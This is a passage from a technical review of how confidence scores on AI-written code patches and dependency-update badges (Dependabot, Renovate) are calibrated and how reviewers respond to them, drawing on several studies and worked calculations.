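Code-repair tools usually show an explanation alongside a patch, and a confidence score may add little to that explanation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the teams' first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI partner. The setting favoured joint work because the organisers had written the questions to bring out different weaknesses in people and AI.

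Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched its answer. One researcher used recordings of the matches to note the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the team's own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence scores for 2.2%. One team followed a system showing 80% confidence over one showing 95% because the less confident system's explanation cited the text of the question, and that system was right.

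Gor and colleagues report that choices based on confidence did barely better than chance. That finding is based on very few decisions, and one breakdown in the paper works out at six right choices out of eleven. The scores also came from systems built by different people, so an 80% from one did not mean the same as an 80% from another. Because nobody varied the scores experimentally, the matches cannot show what teams would have done without the scores. People may also respond to a score without mentioning it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt somewhat surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, with any kind of explanation or none.

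*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment closer to an approval gate, in which expressions of doubt mattered a great deal if they appeared in the right places. The experiment showed participants recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces following someone's instructions. Participants could accept each move, undo it, or ask for clarification. They could not see the board, and only about 36% of the moves were right. The table gives results for four groups of about 42 people each. Its sensitivity column applies the earlier formula to the group averages.

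| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79% | 78% | 0.0 |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.6 |
| Description, with doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 1.0 |
| Description, with doubt where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |

The researchers used the correct answers to attach doubt only to wrong moves, but no real tool has those answers. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the moves that carried an expression of doubt were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves. Participants accepted fewer right moves as well as fewer wrong ones, and the difference in sensitivity from a plain description was not statistically significant. When a right move carried an expression of doubt, participants accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% among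 people who saw the same move with only the description. The study expressed doubt in words rather than percentages, but a low score on a patch would presumably carry the same risk.

### What this suggests for a patch reviewer

None of these experiments involved code, so we can only infer how they apply to patch review. Confidence labels probably lead reviewers to accept high-scoring patches more readily and spend longer on low-scoring ones. Whether reviewers then stop more bad patches depends on how many of those patches have low scores.

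In the earlier example of 1,000 fixes, 800 are labelled 99% and 200 are labelled 79%. Suppose reviewers catch half of all bad fixes without labels, but with labels they catch a quarter of those in the high group and 60% of those in the low group. If the scores are calibrated, the groups contain 8 and 42 bad fixes, and reviewers catch about 27 with labels, compared with 25 without. If the same 50 bad fixes are spread evenly across all 1,000 fixes, the groups contain 40 and 10, and reviewers catch only 16 with labels.

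Reviewers can gather more information than the people predicting incomes, who had only eight facts. A reviewer who doubts a patch can run it or search for other places that use the result. A low score could be useful even if the reviewer's first impression is no better than the tool's, provided it leads to a check that can find the fault. It would help less where the score is low because nobody has written down what the program should do, since the reviewer would be unsure too.

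Confidence scores are more of a problem when the reviewer could recognise a fault that the tool could not. In the empty-basket example, a programmer who knows the shop's code might remember that an average price of zero closes the checkout. If the tool hasn't taken this rule into account, the rule won't lower its score, so the patch may be labelled 95%. The label would then discourage the programmer from reading the patch closely when their knowledge would be most useful.

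Reviewers probably won't learn from experience to discount an inflated score either. If a tool is right 95% of the time, about two or three of every 50 fixes are bad, and the reviewer may never hear about them. The participants who learned to discount an overconfident AI saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials and were told about each one immediately. Warning reviewers that the tool is overconfident may mainly lead them to reject more good patches, as it did with the city photographs. A team that knows its tool's real success rate at each score would do better to correct the displayed score.

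## Confidence scores for generated code: how they are made and how programmers used them

To correct a tool's confidence scores, a team needs the raw score of each past fix and a record of which fixes were right. Both are harder to get than they sound, because some scoring methods barely separate good fixes from bad ones, and whether a fix counts as right can depend on the standard used.

### Where the number comes from

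A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token it might write next, so a tool can build a confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the fix. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but this penalises long fixes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared five other ways of combining them. Two average the probabilities over the whole fix, one with the ordinary mean and one with the geometric mean. The other three use only the least certain tokens, and the simplest takes the single lowest probability.

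Suppose a fix has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.30. The ordinary mean is 0.96, the geometric mean 0.93 and the minimum 0.30. Most of a typical fix repeats the surrounding code, and the model predicts those tokens almost perfectly, so an average hides low probabilities on the few tokens that had plausible alternatives. In the empty-basket patch, the important token is the zero that the new code returns. The minimum would be low if the model gave that zero a low probability, but the model may give it a high one if most programs return zero in this situation.

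This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer. A tool can instead run the model repeatedly on the same fault and count how often the results agree. If 17 of 20 attempts make the same change, the score is 85%. The repeated runs cost money and take time, and a wrong fix gets a high score if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how likely its code is to be right. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) waited until the model had written the code, then asked in a separate request for a number between 0 and 1 and the reasoning behind it. They warn that such a number may reflect language patterns more than real uncertainty.

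### Measuring the error and correcting it

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the fixes into bands by score, usually ten, and compare the average score in each band with the share of fixes that were right. With N fixes in total and n of them in a given band,

ECE = sum over bands of (n/N) × |share right − average score|.

For example, a tool might score 100 fixes as follows.

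| Score shown | Fixes | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, so the scores are off by nine percentage points on average.

Giving every fix a score of 72% would produce an ECE of zero here, even though it wouldn't help programmers tell fixes apart, so researchers often report the Brier score too. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the result, counting a right fix as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The constant 72% has a Brier score of 0.202. The scores in the table have a slightly worse one, 0.204, because their overconfidence outweighs the benefit of separating more reliable fixes from less reliable ones. If the tool showed 80%, 70% and 55% instead, the Brier score would fall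 to 0.193.

Platt scaling is a common way to make that correction. It converts a raw score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b)).

The team chooses w and b to fit past fixes whose results it knows. If the best fit is w = 4 and b = −3, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 69% and a raw score of 0.30 becomes 14%. With a positive w, the curve keeps the fixes in the same order, so it cannot correct a bad ranking. If good and bad fixes have nearly the same raw scores, the best w is close to zero and every fix gets a score of roughly the average success rate.

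Lin and colleagues tested 14 openly available models on three tasks: repairing ordinary bugs, repairing security vulnerabilities, and revising code in response to a reviewer's comment, which they call code refinement. When they applied Platt scaling to the average token probability, five of the models had all their bug-fix scores in a single ten-point band. The same thing happened with 11 models on vulnerability repair, where a patch counted as correct if it satisfied a security scanner.

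### Three meanings of "correct"

Lin and colleagues used three definitions of a correct fix. The strictest required the model's code to be identical to the human developer's fix, apart from spacing. A looser definition accepted any change that brought the code closer to the human fix. For vulnerabilities, they also counted a patch as correct if the scanner's original warning went away and no new one appeared. The table shows the model that did best on each task.

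| Task and model | Identical to the human fix | Closer to the human fix | Passes the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, CodeLlama-70B | 40.5% | 66.8% | not tested |
| Vulnerability repair, Llama-3.1-70B | 9.7% | 31.2% | 72.9% |
| Code refinement, CodeLlama-70B | 51.8% | 72.4% | not tested |

The same set of vulnerability patches was therefore 10%, 31% or 73% correct, depending on how correctness was defined. A score calibrated against the scanner would average about 73% on these patches. That is the chance that the scanner no longer flags the code, but a reviewer might read it as the chance that the patch is safe to merge. The patch could still break something the scanner doesn't check. Requiring a match with the human fix is too strict, because a good repair can be written in many ways. Neither definition would catch the closed checkout in the empty-basket example unless the human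 developer had thought of it.

### Why one curve may not fit every fix

On bug repair, the minimum token probability worked well with ordinary Platt scaling. Its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08, and for most models the scores covered seven or more of the ten bands. Brier scores also improved. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the smaller models, matched the human fix 28.8% of the time, so giving every fix a confidence of 28.8% would yield a Brier score of about 0.21. The minimum token probability lowered it to 0.14.

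Reviewers could learn much less from the vulnerability scores. For Llama-3.1-70B, the scaled minimum token probability had a Brier score of 0.19 against the scanner's verdicts, while labelling every patch "73%" would have given 0.20. The scaled probability's ECE was only 0.05, but it hardly helped to identify the patches that failed.

Code refinement had a different problem. Even with the minimum token probability, the ECE reached 0.21 when correct meant identical to the human fix and 0.26 when it meant closer to it. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one curve to all the examples, which assumes that a given raw score corresponds to the same accuracy for every kind of fix. Suppose a raw score of 0.9 goes with 90% accuracy on missing checks and 60% accuracy on requests to reorganise code. If the two are equally common, a single curve will show about 75% for both, which is 15 points too low for missing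 checks and 15 points too high for reorganisation requests.

The bug fixes in the study all responded to fixed scanner rules, whereas the review comments ranged from specific defects to vague suggestions about design. The comments used for testing also differed noticeably from those used to fit the curve. A low token probability is harder to interpret when a request is open-ended, because the model may have several good ways to continue. For the review comments, averages over the whole revision ranked right revisions above wrong ones slightly better than the minimum token probability did, but their scores were too close together for Platt scaling to use.

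Lin and colleagues' remedy, local Platt scaling, groups past examples by the similarity of their text and raw scores, then fits a separate curve to each group. A new fix gets the curve of the group it most resembles. With the minimum token probability as the raw score, this reduced the ECE on code refinement for 12 of the 14 models when "correct" meant closer to the human fix, including a drop from 0.25 to 0.10 for CodeLlama-7B. On bug repair, where a single curve already did well, the gains were mostly 0.01 to 0.04.

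These gains are a best case, because the published results use the settings that performed best on the test examples. For two of the models, though, Lin and colleagues found that 20–40% of the test examples were enough to choose good settings. A team copying the method would still need many past results, since the researchers fitted their curves to 1,600–1,900 past examples per task.

The study also tried withholding fixes that scored below a cut-off. For CodeLlama-70B's bug fixes, which counted as correct only if they were identical to the human fix, scores based on whole-fix averages never went above 0.44. The better methods supported cut-offs up to 0.73. None of the methods could have justified a "95% confident" label on these fixes. The study covered only older open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Today's strongest models are right much more often and might support higher scores.

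### Scores for the security of code

Siddiq and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence indicates that its code is secure. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that tend to produce vulnerabilities. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood a test attack. Between 5% and 17% of the programs were secure, depending on the model and its settings.

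Token probabilities were almost useless for judging whether generated code was secure, because they measure how predictable the text is, and insecure code can be very predictable. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities averaged about 95%, while about 14% of its programs were secure.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini how confident it was that its code was secure, its answers averaged about 60%, but only 14% of its programs were secure. Part of this 46-point gap comes from the wording of the question, which told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, whereas the study counted every program that failed them as insecure. About 36% of the programs passed, and about 39% of those were secure, so the model was overconfident by about 20 points on the question it was asked. Its expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, from 0.46 to 0.29, when the researchers left out the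 programs that failed their functional tests.

Two of the methods in the study are worse than their low ECEs suggest. The ECE of sampling-based consistency was near zero because its confidence score was the share of 20 programs for the same task that passed the tests, which is the same success rate that the ECE compares it with. A tool without those tests could not calculate this score. Another method had the model list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number. With GPT-4o-mini at its most random setting, this lowered the ECE to about 0.07. However, the average confidence score was then about 15%, and the Brier score of 0.12 was no better than the 0.11 that a constant confidence score of 12% would have produced.

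A reviewer mainly needs to know how often high-scoring code is bad. Of all the programs GPT-4o-mini generated, 34% were insecure but received a confidence score of at least 80%. Siddiq and colleagues treat this figure as the failure rate among high-scoring programs, but that rate must be much higher. Only 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if every one of them also scored at least 80%, 34 of every 48 high-scoring programs, or about 70%, would be insecure.

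The study's second experiment is closer to the work of a patch reviewer. The models received descriptions of 125 real vulnerabilities along with parts of the affected projects, wrote patches, and then gave their confidence that each patch was secure. Only 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were secure, while 83.2% were insecure but had confidence scores of at least 80%. A rule of merging every patch that scored at least 80% would have accepted nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's insecure patches and about four in five of the insecure patches from the other two models.

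Some of those patches stopped the project from building, so an automated check would have rejected them before they reached a reviewer. Among patches that built, the ECE was still around 0.5 for all three models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are small, old models by current standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's tools. But they show that confidence scores can be badly wrong on real projects when nobody has corrected them against results.

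Repairing low-scoring programs did not lead to better code either. In a further experiment, the researchers returned programs with a corrected security score below 50% to the model for up to three rounds of repair. At most 2.4% became secure. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next, the repairs broke about 70% of the programs that had previously worked.

### Marking the doubtful parts of the code

A tool can also show uncertainty inside the code by highlighting the tokens most likely to be wrong. This could save a reviewer time, since a single score for the whole fix doesn't show where to look. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this highlighting with 30 programmers at a large technology company. The programmers did three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each, starting from faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex model.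 They could edit and test the code.

The code had no highlights in one task, highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability in another, and highlights on the tokens that programmers were likely to edit in the third. To find the likely edits, the researchers had watched six other programmers correct each piece of code and highlighted whatever at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text overall, and the researchers randomised which task came with which kind.

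| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran into the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Participants finished significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They also finished faster than with no highlights, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), and the time limit probably made it look smaller than it was. Participants added significantly less code with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit.

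Highlighting likely edits led participants to make changes they would not otherwise have made. They changed 65% of these tokens when they could see the highlights and 47% without any highlighting. Participants largely ignored the highlights on low-probability tokens, changing 26% of them with highlighting and 23% without. One participant described these highlights as noise.

A model can be unsure of a correct token. Codex was often uncertain where it named a variable or began a new statement, because many continuations would have worked. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, a stray "0" in the code made every answer wrong. The version that highlighted likely edits marked only that "0", while the version that highlighted low-probability tokens marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

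In the base 7 task, removing the "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed on a special case they didn't cover. Three of the nine participants who had the likely edits highlighted submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those in the first group submitted the faulty code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5. The numbers are far too small to establish over-reliance, but several participants said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. Highlighting cannot mark missing code, so it may encourage errors of omission. In the empty-basket example, the problem is in a part of the program that the patch doesn't change.

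Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up with one overall confidence score for the whole piece of code. Most disliked it. One said that 80% and 90% would feel much the same, and another said they would probably throw away low-scoring code and write it again. The second response resembles that of the pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice. But participants were reacting to a mock-up in an interview, and the researchers did not measure what people would do with such a score.

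The experiment tested likely-edit highlighting under ideal conditions, because the predictions came from people editing the same code. A real tool would have to learn from large logs of edits to other code, and could not learn about faults that programmers routinely overlook. The participants had ten minutes to get faulty code working, with tests to guide them, whereas a reviewer decides whether to accept code that usually passes its tests already.

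Later work has tried to improve the highlights. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) develops calibrated scores for individual lines and tokens, so that programmers can focus on the parts most likely to need changing. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a code editor extension that takes into account whether an alternative token would change what the code means. The extension also explains the alternatives and lets the programmer switch to one.

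### A score on a pull request

Some commercial tools already show reviewers an overall score. Greptile sells an AI system that reviews pull requests and gives each one a confidence score from 1 to 5. According to Greptile's *AI Code Reviews*, a score of 4 or 5 means the team can merge the change immediately or after minor fixes, while a score of 1 to 3 means the team should address the feedback, rework the change or rethink it. Other products base their scores on test results from other projects, and Meta has used scores that rate the risk of a change.

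A grade of 5 isn't a probability, so nobody can tell whether it is calibrated without counting how many changes with that grade later fail. Greptile warns that a high score means only that its reviewer found nothing concerning, and advises against using scores to skip review entirely, but a busy reviewer who sees a 5 has little reason to remember the warning. A score that comes with advice to merge is also close to the command displays in the icing experiments, which did more harm than status displays when they were wrong.

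### The missing experiment

A short search found no experiment that clearly varies the confidence score on a proposed patch and measures how often people accept it. Two studies come close. In one, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci asked 72 master's students in computer science to adopt or reject security patches produced by automated repair tools, some of which were wrong. They then told the students that certain patches came from tools specialising in security, which was not always true, and recorded whether anyone changed their mind. Such a claim might influence a reviewer much as a high score would, but it applies to the tool rather than the individual patch.

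In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers accepted or rejected an AI reviewer's recommendations on Python code under three conditions, each with an easy, a medium and a hard change. The code came from a real repository, but the participants had no stake in it and faced no consequences for accepting a wrong recommendation, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

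A direct test would show the same patches to different reviewers with a high score, a low score or no score, and would include patches that the researchers knew to be bad. The researchers would have to report acceptance of good and bad patches separately. The test would also take a lot of programmers' time. If a high score lowered the share of bad patches that reviewers caught from 50% to 40%, each group would need nearly 400 independent decisions on bad patches to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At ten minutes per patch, that is about 65 hours per group for the bad patches alone.

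## Compatibility and merge-confidence badges on dependency updates

Nobody seems to have run that test, but bots that update software packages have shown scores on their pull requests for years, and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of the resulting decisions. These bots follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and they usually propose a new version number rather than new code. The reviewer still faces much the same choice as with an AI-written patch.

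### What the bots propose

Most programs use dependencies, which are packages that other people write and maintain. The online shop might use a package of statistical functions to calculate its average prices, and its files would record the package's version, say 2.4.1. When the maintainers release version 2.4.2, a bot opens a pull request that changes the number. The reviewer may see only one altered line, but merging it brings in everything the maintainers have changed since 2.4.1.

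Under the usual numbering scheme, maintainers raise the first number for changes that may break programs using the package (a major update), the second for new features (a minor update), and the third for bug fixes. The scheme works only if they know what will break. If version 2.4.1 crashed when asked for the average of an empty list and version 2.4.2 returned zero, they would reasonably call that a bug fix, but it would still stop the shop's checkout from working.

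*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He et al., 2022) cites a study in which developers merged only 32% of the pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early dependency-update bot. The developers suspected that the updates would break their code and were tired of the notifications. Dependabot, which launched in 2017 and which GitHub bought in 2019, provides a compatibility score intended to reduce this suspicion.

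### How little five out of five proves

Dependabot proposes the same update to many projects at once, and each project's automated checks run on its own copy of the pull request. Dependabot collects the results. Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, give the formula:

compatibility score = successful updates / candidate updates.

A candidate update is a pull request that moves the same package from the same old version to the same new one, in a project whose checks were passing beforehand. It counts as successful if the checks still pass, whether or not anyone merges it. With fewer than five candidate updates, the badge shows "unknown".

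The score is therefore a count of real results, unlike a language model's estimate of its own accuracy. An AI-written patch to the shop's own code can't have such a score, because no other project needs the patch, so none can test it.

A count can still mislead if it is small. Rombaut and colleagues suggest showing an interval around the score. They treat every possible pass rate as equally likely at first, then update on the results. For S successes and F failures, this gives a beta distribution (a curve over the values from 0 to 1) with a = 1 + S and b = 1 + F. Its standard deviation is

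σ = √(ab / [(a + b)²(a + b + 1)]).

Their 90% interval extends 1.65σ on either side of the score, but never goes below 0% or above 100%. With five successes out of five, a is 6, b is 1 and σ is 0.124, so the interval runs from 80% to 100%. The last column below shows the chance, a/(a + b), that the next project's checks pass.

| Successful updates | Score on the badge | 90% interval | Chance that the next one passes |
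|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 80–100% | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 85–100% | 91% |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 97–100% | 98% |

The badge ranks the first update above the other two, although that update has the least evidence. One of the five successes may be the reviewer's own project, whose result the reviewer has already seen.

For the first update, the interval is also too narrow. The figure of 1.65 assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but when there are no failures the curve peaks at 100% and has a long tail below. On the same starting assumption, the chance that the true pass rate is below r is r⁶, or 26% when r is 80%. A true 90% interval would have to reach down to 68%. It would take 44 successes in a row to be 90% sure that more than 95% of projects will pass.

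### Missing scores and high scores

Rombaut and colleagues collected 618,045 score records from Dependabot and 579,206 pull requests it had opened in 7,733 projects up to June 2021. Only 17% of the records had the five candidate updates needed for a badge. The share was higher among the updates those projects received, since many involved popular packages, but the paper reports it as 57% in one place and 83% in another.

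He and colleagues found far fewer scores than Rombaut and colleagues did. They read the badges on 502,752 routine updates in 1,823 active GitHub projects, and only 3.4% showed a number. They also checked 1,629 possible updates to 20 very popular JavaScript packages, and 98.5% of those were "unknown". Rombaut and colleagues counted candidate updates in Dependabot's records, while He and colleagues looked at what the badge displayed. That may explain part of the gap, because some updates had plenty of test results and still no score. Dependabot's maintainers told He and colleagues that the reasons were confidential.

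One cause of the shortage is that every pair of versions has its own score. A project that moves from 2.4.0 to 2.4.2 adds nothing to the score for moving from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. Rombaut and colleagues calculated that pooling old versions that differ only in the third number would raise the share of records with enough data from 17% to 39%, and that also pooling those that differ in the second number would raise it to 68%. But the score would then no longer be specific to the update on the screen.

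Among the records with at least five candidate updates, enough for a badge, 76% had scores above 90%, as did 89% of the updates that the sampled projects had received. Half of the records had an interval that extended more than 15 points from the score. A perfect score based on seven or fewer candidate updates has an interval that wide, but its badge looks the same as one based on thousands.

Weak tests could also produce high scores. Rombaut and colleagues sorted the checks on the pull requests by name and classed 11% of the checks as useless for judging compatibility, such as a script that adds a label. Only about 1% of candidate updates had nothing but useless checks, though 94% of these counted as successes. Nearly all candidate updates had at least one check that built or tested the program. But a program can build correctly and still behave wrongly, and many projects' tests exercise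 little of their dependencies' code. Rombaut and colleagues cite an experiment by Hejderup and Gousios in which projects' tests caught on average 47% of the faults planted in packages the projects used directly.

If real faults are about as hard to catch, an update that breaks one project in ten will fail the checks in only 4.7% of projects, and its score will be about 95%. Collecting more results narrows the interval around 95% but doesn't help the checks catch the missed faults. Rombaut and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to projects with thorough tests as well as showing an interval. Their support for the interval is weaker than they suggest, because they cite the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that confidence intervals help people calibrate their trust, but participants in that experiment saw a single figure without an interval.

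A badge could also show how much evidence there is by using a count instead of a percentage. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) describes a tool, Pin-Freshener, that scores an update by the number of other projects whose tests still pass after it, or zero if any project's tests fail. Five successes out of five would score 5, and a hundred out of a hundred would score 100. But 99 out of 100 would score zero, even if the one failure had nothing to do with the update.

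### Did developers follow the score?

He and colleagues compared the score on each update with whether developers merged it.

| Compatibility score | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 70.0% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30.2% |
| 80% to below 90% | 1,605 | 67.5% |
| 90% to below 95% | 1,794 | 73.2% |
| 95% to below 100% | 2,228 | 84.4% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80.3% |

Developers merged few updates with scores below 80% and most of those above 90%. Across version pairs, the correlation between score and merge rate was 0.37, which He and colleagues call weak. Updates with a perfect score were merged slightly less often than those with scores just below 100%. A score between 95% and 100% requires at least 20 candidate updates, while a perfect score requires only five, so the near-perfect scores may belong to better-tested updates of more popular packages.

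In a survey of 131 developers from these projects, 26% agreed that the score, when available, effectively showed whether an update would break their code, 28% disagreed, and 46% were neutral. Many had probably seen too few scores to judge. One developer who used Dependabot a lot had not known the feature existed, and another said it had never worked for them. Six said without being asked that Dependabot works well only in projects with good tests of their own.

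### The badge or the project's own tests

The table does not show that the badge influenced anybody. An update that fails the checks in many projects gets a lower score, and it probably fails the checks in the reviewer's project too. The reviewer may reject it because of the failed check without ever looking at the badge.

Merge rates can rise strongly with the score even if every developer ignores the badge. Suppose developers merge 85% of updates that pass the project's own checks and 28% of those that fail. The 28% figure is the share of failing updates that developers merged in Rombaut and colleagues' data. If a project's chance of passing equals the score, developers will merge 83% of updates scored 97%, 62% of those scored 60% and 39% of those scored 20%.

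He and colleagues found a merge rate of 30% for scores below 80%, which is lower than this simple model would predict unless most of those scores were close to zero. The badge may have discouraged developers from merging. But low scores may also have been more common on major updates, which often require changes to the project's own code first.

Projects also differ in how readily they merge any update. In *Securing Dependencies*, Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues studied 4,195 Dependabot security updates in JavaScript projects and found that developers merged 57% of them. Projects with tests and automated checks merged more. Rombaut and colleagues tried to predict which updates would be merged. They measured how often their model ranked a merged update above an unmerged one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. With the compatibility score alone, the model did so 62% of the time. For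 updates with too few results for a badge, it did so 76% of the time using the project's own history, and the most useful part of that history was the number of Dependabot updates the project had merged before.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between bots. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) examined nf-core, a community that shares software pipelines for analysing scientific data. Its members merged 98.5% of pull requests from Renovate, which has a fuller set of badges, and 72.1% of those from Dependabot. The study suggests that Renovate's updates suited nf-core's review process, and the two bots may also have proposed different kinds of update.

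An update can go unmerged without a developer rejecting it. He and colleagues examined ten updates that had closed unmerged after some human activity, and found that Dependabot had closed nine of them because they were out of date. Neither study of the score recorded which merged updates later caused trouble, so nobody can calculate a detection rate or say whether high scores led developers to accept bad updates they would otherwise have caught.

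The badge shows a percentage only when there are at least five candidate updates, and researchers could use this threshold to isolate the badge's effect. An update with four successes out of four shows "unknown", and one with five out of five shows "100%", although the evidence is nearly the same. If developers merged noticeably more of the second kind, the badge would be the likely reason. This comparison requires the score that was on the screen when the developer decided, which He and colleagues could not recover. Collecting such data is possible, since Rombaut and colleagues recorded scores three times a day for about four months to check how stable they were.

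### Renovate's four grades

According to Renovate's *Merge Confidence*, the tool shows up to four badges, which give the age of the new version, the share of the package's Renovate users who have adopted it, the share of updates that passed their tests, and an overall confidence grade.

| Grade | What Renovate means by it |
|---|---|
| Low | The update probably contains breaking changes |
| Neutral | There are too few data, or the data don't settle the question |
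| High | Age, adoption and tests together imply a very low chance of breaking changes |
| Very High | The update is months old and has either high adoption or a very high pass rate |

A version's age and adoption can reveal problems that tests miss. If a new version corrupts data, some early users will probably complain or go back to the old one. Renovate also gives more weight to organisations, private projects and projects with reliable tests, which is close to what Rombaut and colleagues recommend. On JavaScript's main package registry, where maintainers can withdraw a new version within three days of release, no version can get a High grade until that period ends.

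Nobody outside Mend, the company that makes Renovate, can check how well the grades work, because the algorithm is private and "a very low chance" is not a number. The definitions also vary. Mend's *Configure your repository scan to use Smart Merge Control* describes a Low grade as a sign that the update will probably fail the project's tests, and its definition of Very High leaves out age. The two definitions of Low are not equivalent, because an update can pass every test and still contain a breaking change.

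### When the score makes the decision

Renovate users can write rules that act on the grade. A sample rule from Mend gathers all minor and bug-fix updates graded High or Very High into one pull request and merges it automatically. Mend also suggests stopping the bot from opening pull requests for updates graded Low, which means no reviewer sees them.

Automatic merging also removes some of the usual signs of review. Renovate waits for the required tests to pass before merging and assigns a reviewer only if they fail. It can also skip the pull request and add the change directly to the project's main branch. If a project requires an approval, the team can install a helper app that marks Renovate's automatic merges as approved, so the project's history records an approval that no person gave.

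A reviewer can override the grade as long as it is only advice. The shop's programmer might see a High grade on version 2.4.2, read in the release notes that empty lists now average zero, and realize that the change could affect the checkout. An automatic rule can't use that knowledge unless someone has written it into a test.

The meaning of the score also matters more. With the costs used earlier, a change is worth accepting unread only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. A Dependabot badge of 100% clears that threshold, but if it comes from five successes out of five, the estimated chance of passing is 86%, before allowing for faults that tests miss. A reviewer might allow for the small sample, but a rule based only on the percentage cannot.

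GitHub's *dependabot/fetch-metadata* describes a tool that passes the compatibility score to a project's own merging rules and reports an unknown score as 0. A rule that merges every update scoring 95% or above will safely leave updates with unknown scores unmerged, but it will seldom merge anything, because only 2.5% of updates in He and colleagues' data had such a score. A rule that closes every update scoring below 50% would close nearly all of them, because untested updates get the same 0 as updates that failed everywhere.

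Automatic merging can also raise Renovate's grade for a new version, because each project that merges the version automatically counts as an adopter, and high adoption helps a version reach Very High. Some of the apparent agreement among users may therefore come from other projects' automatic merge rules. The grade still depends on some projects adopting the update early, since an update that every project delays will have no adopters.

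Removing the reviewer may still do very little harm. Renovate's maintainers recommend automatic merging for any update that the user would merge anyway. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who approves whatever has passed its tests has a detection rate of zero, so the review takes time and prevents nothing. In He and colleagues' survey, 19 developers asked for automatic merging, and one said their tests already let 99.99% of updates through automatically.

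Public bodies in Britain have reached different conclusions. The GOV.UK manual page *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* tells teams to merge automatically whenever possible. It warns that human review "may not offer significant security benefits" and relies mainly on tests and security scans. GOV.UK's merging tool, *govuk-dependabot-merger*, uses the type of version change and whether the project's checks have passed, not a confidence score. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* has made automatic merging of minor updates the default since August 2026, and tells teams to choose their level based on how much they trust their own tests.

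The Office of the Public Guardian advises its teams against automatic merging because nobody is responsible for the merge, especially if it happens at night or on a public holiday. GOV.UK's tool partly addresses this concern by not running at weekends or on bank holidays. Requiring a person to click to approve each merge would not fully address it either. One developer in He and colleagues' survey described merging about 60 updates a day with no way of knowing whether an attacker had published one of them, and wanted a central authority to check new versions instead.

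## Experiments on accepting suggested code revisions

Reviewers can see and judge the new lines in a suggested code revision, whereas developers who merge a dependency update rarely see the code that comes with it. Researchers have also run experiments with revisions they knew to be right or wrong, so they could measure how often people accept bad changes. They cannot measure this from the Dependabot records.

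### Wrong revisions in complex code

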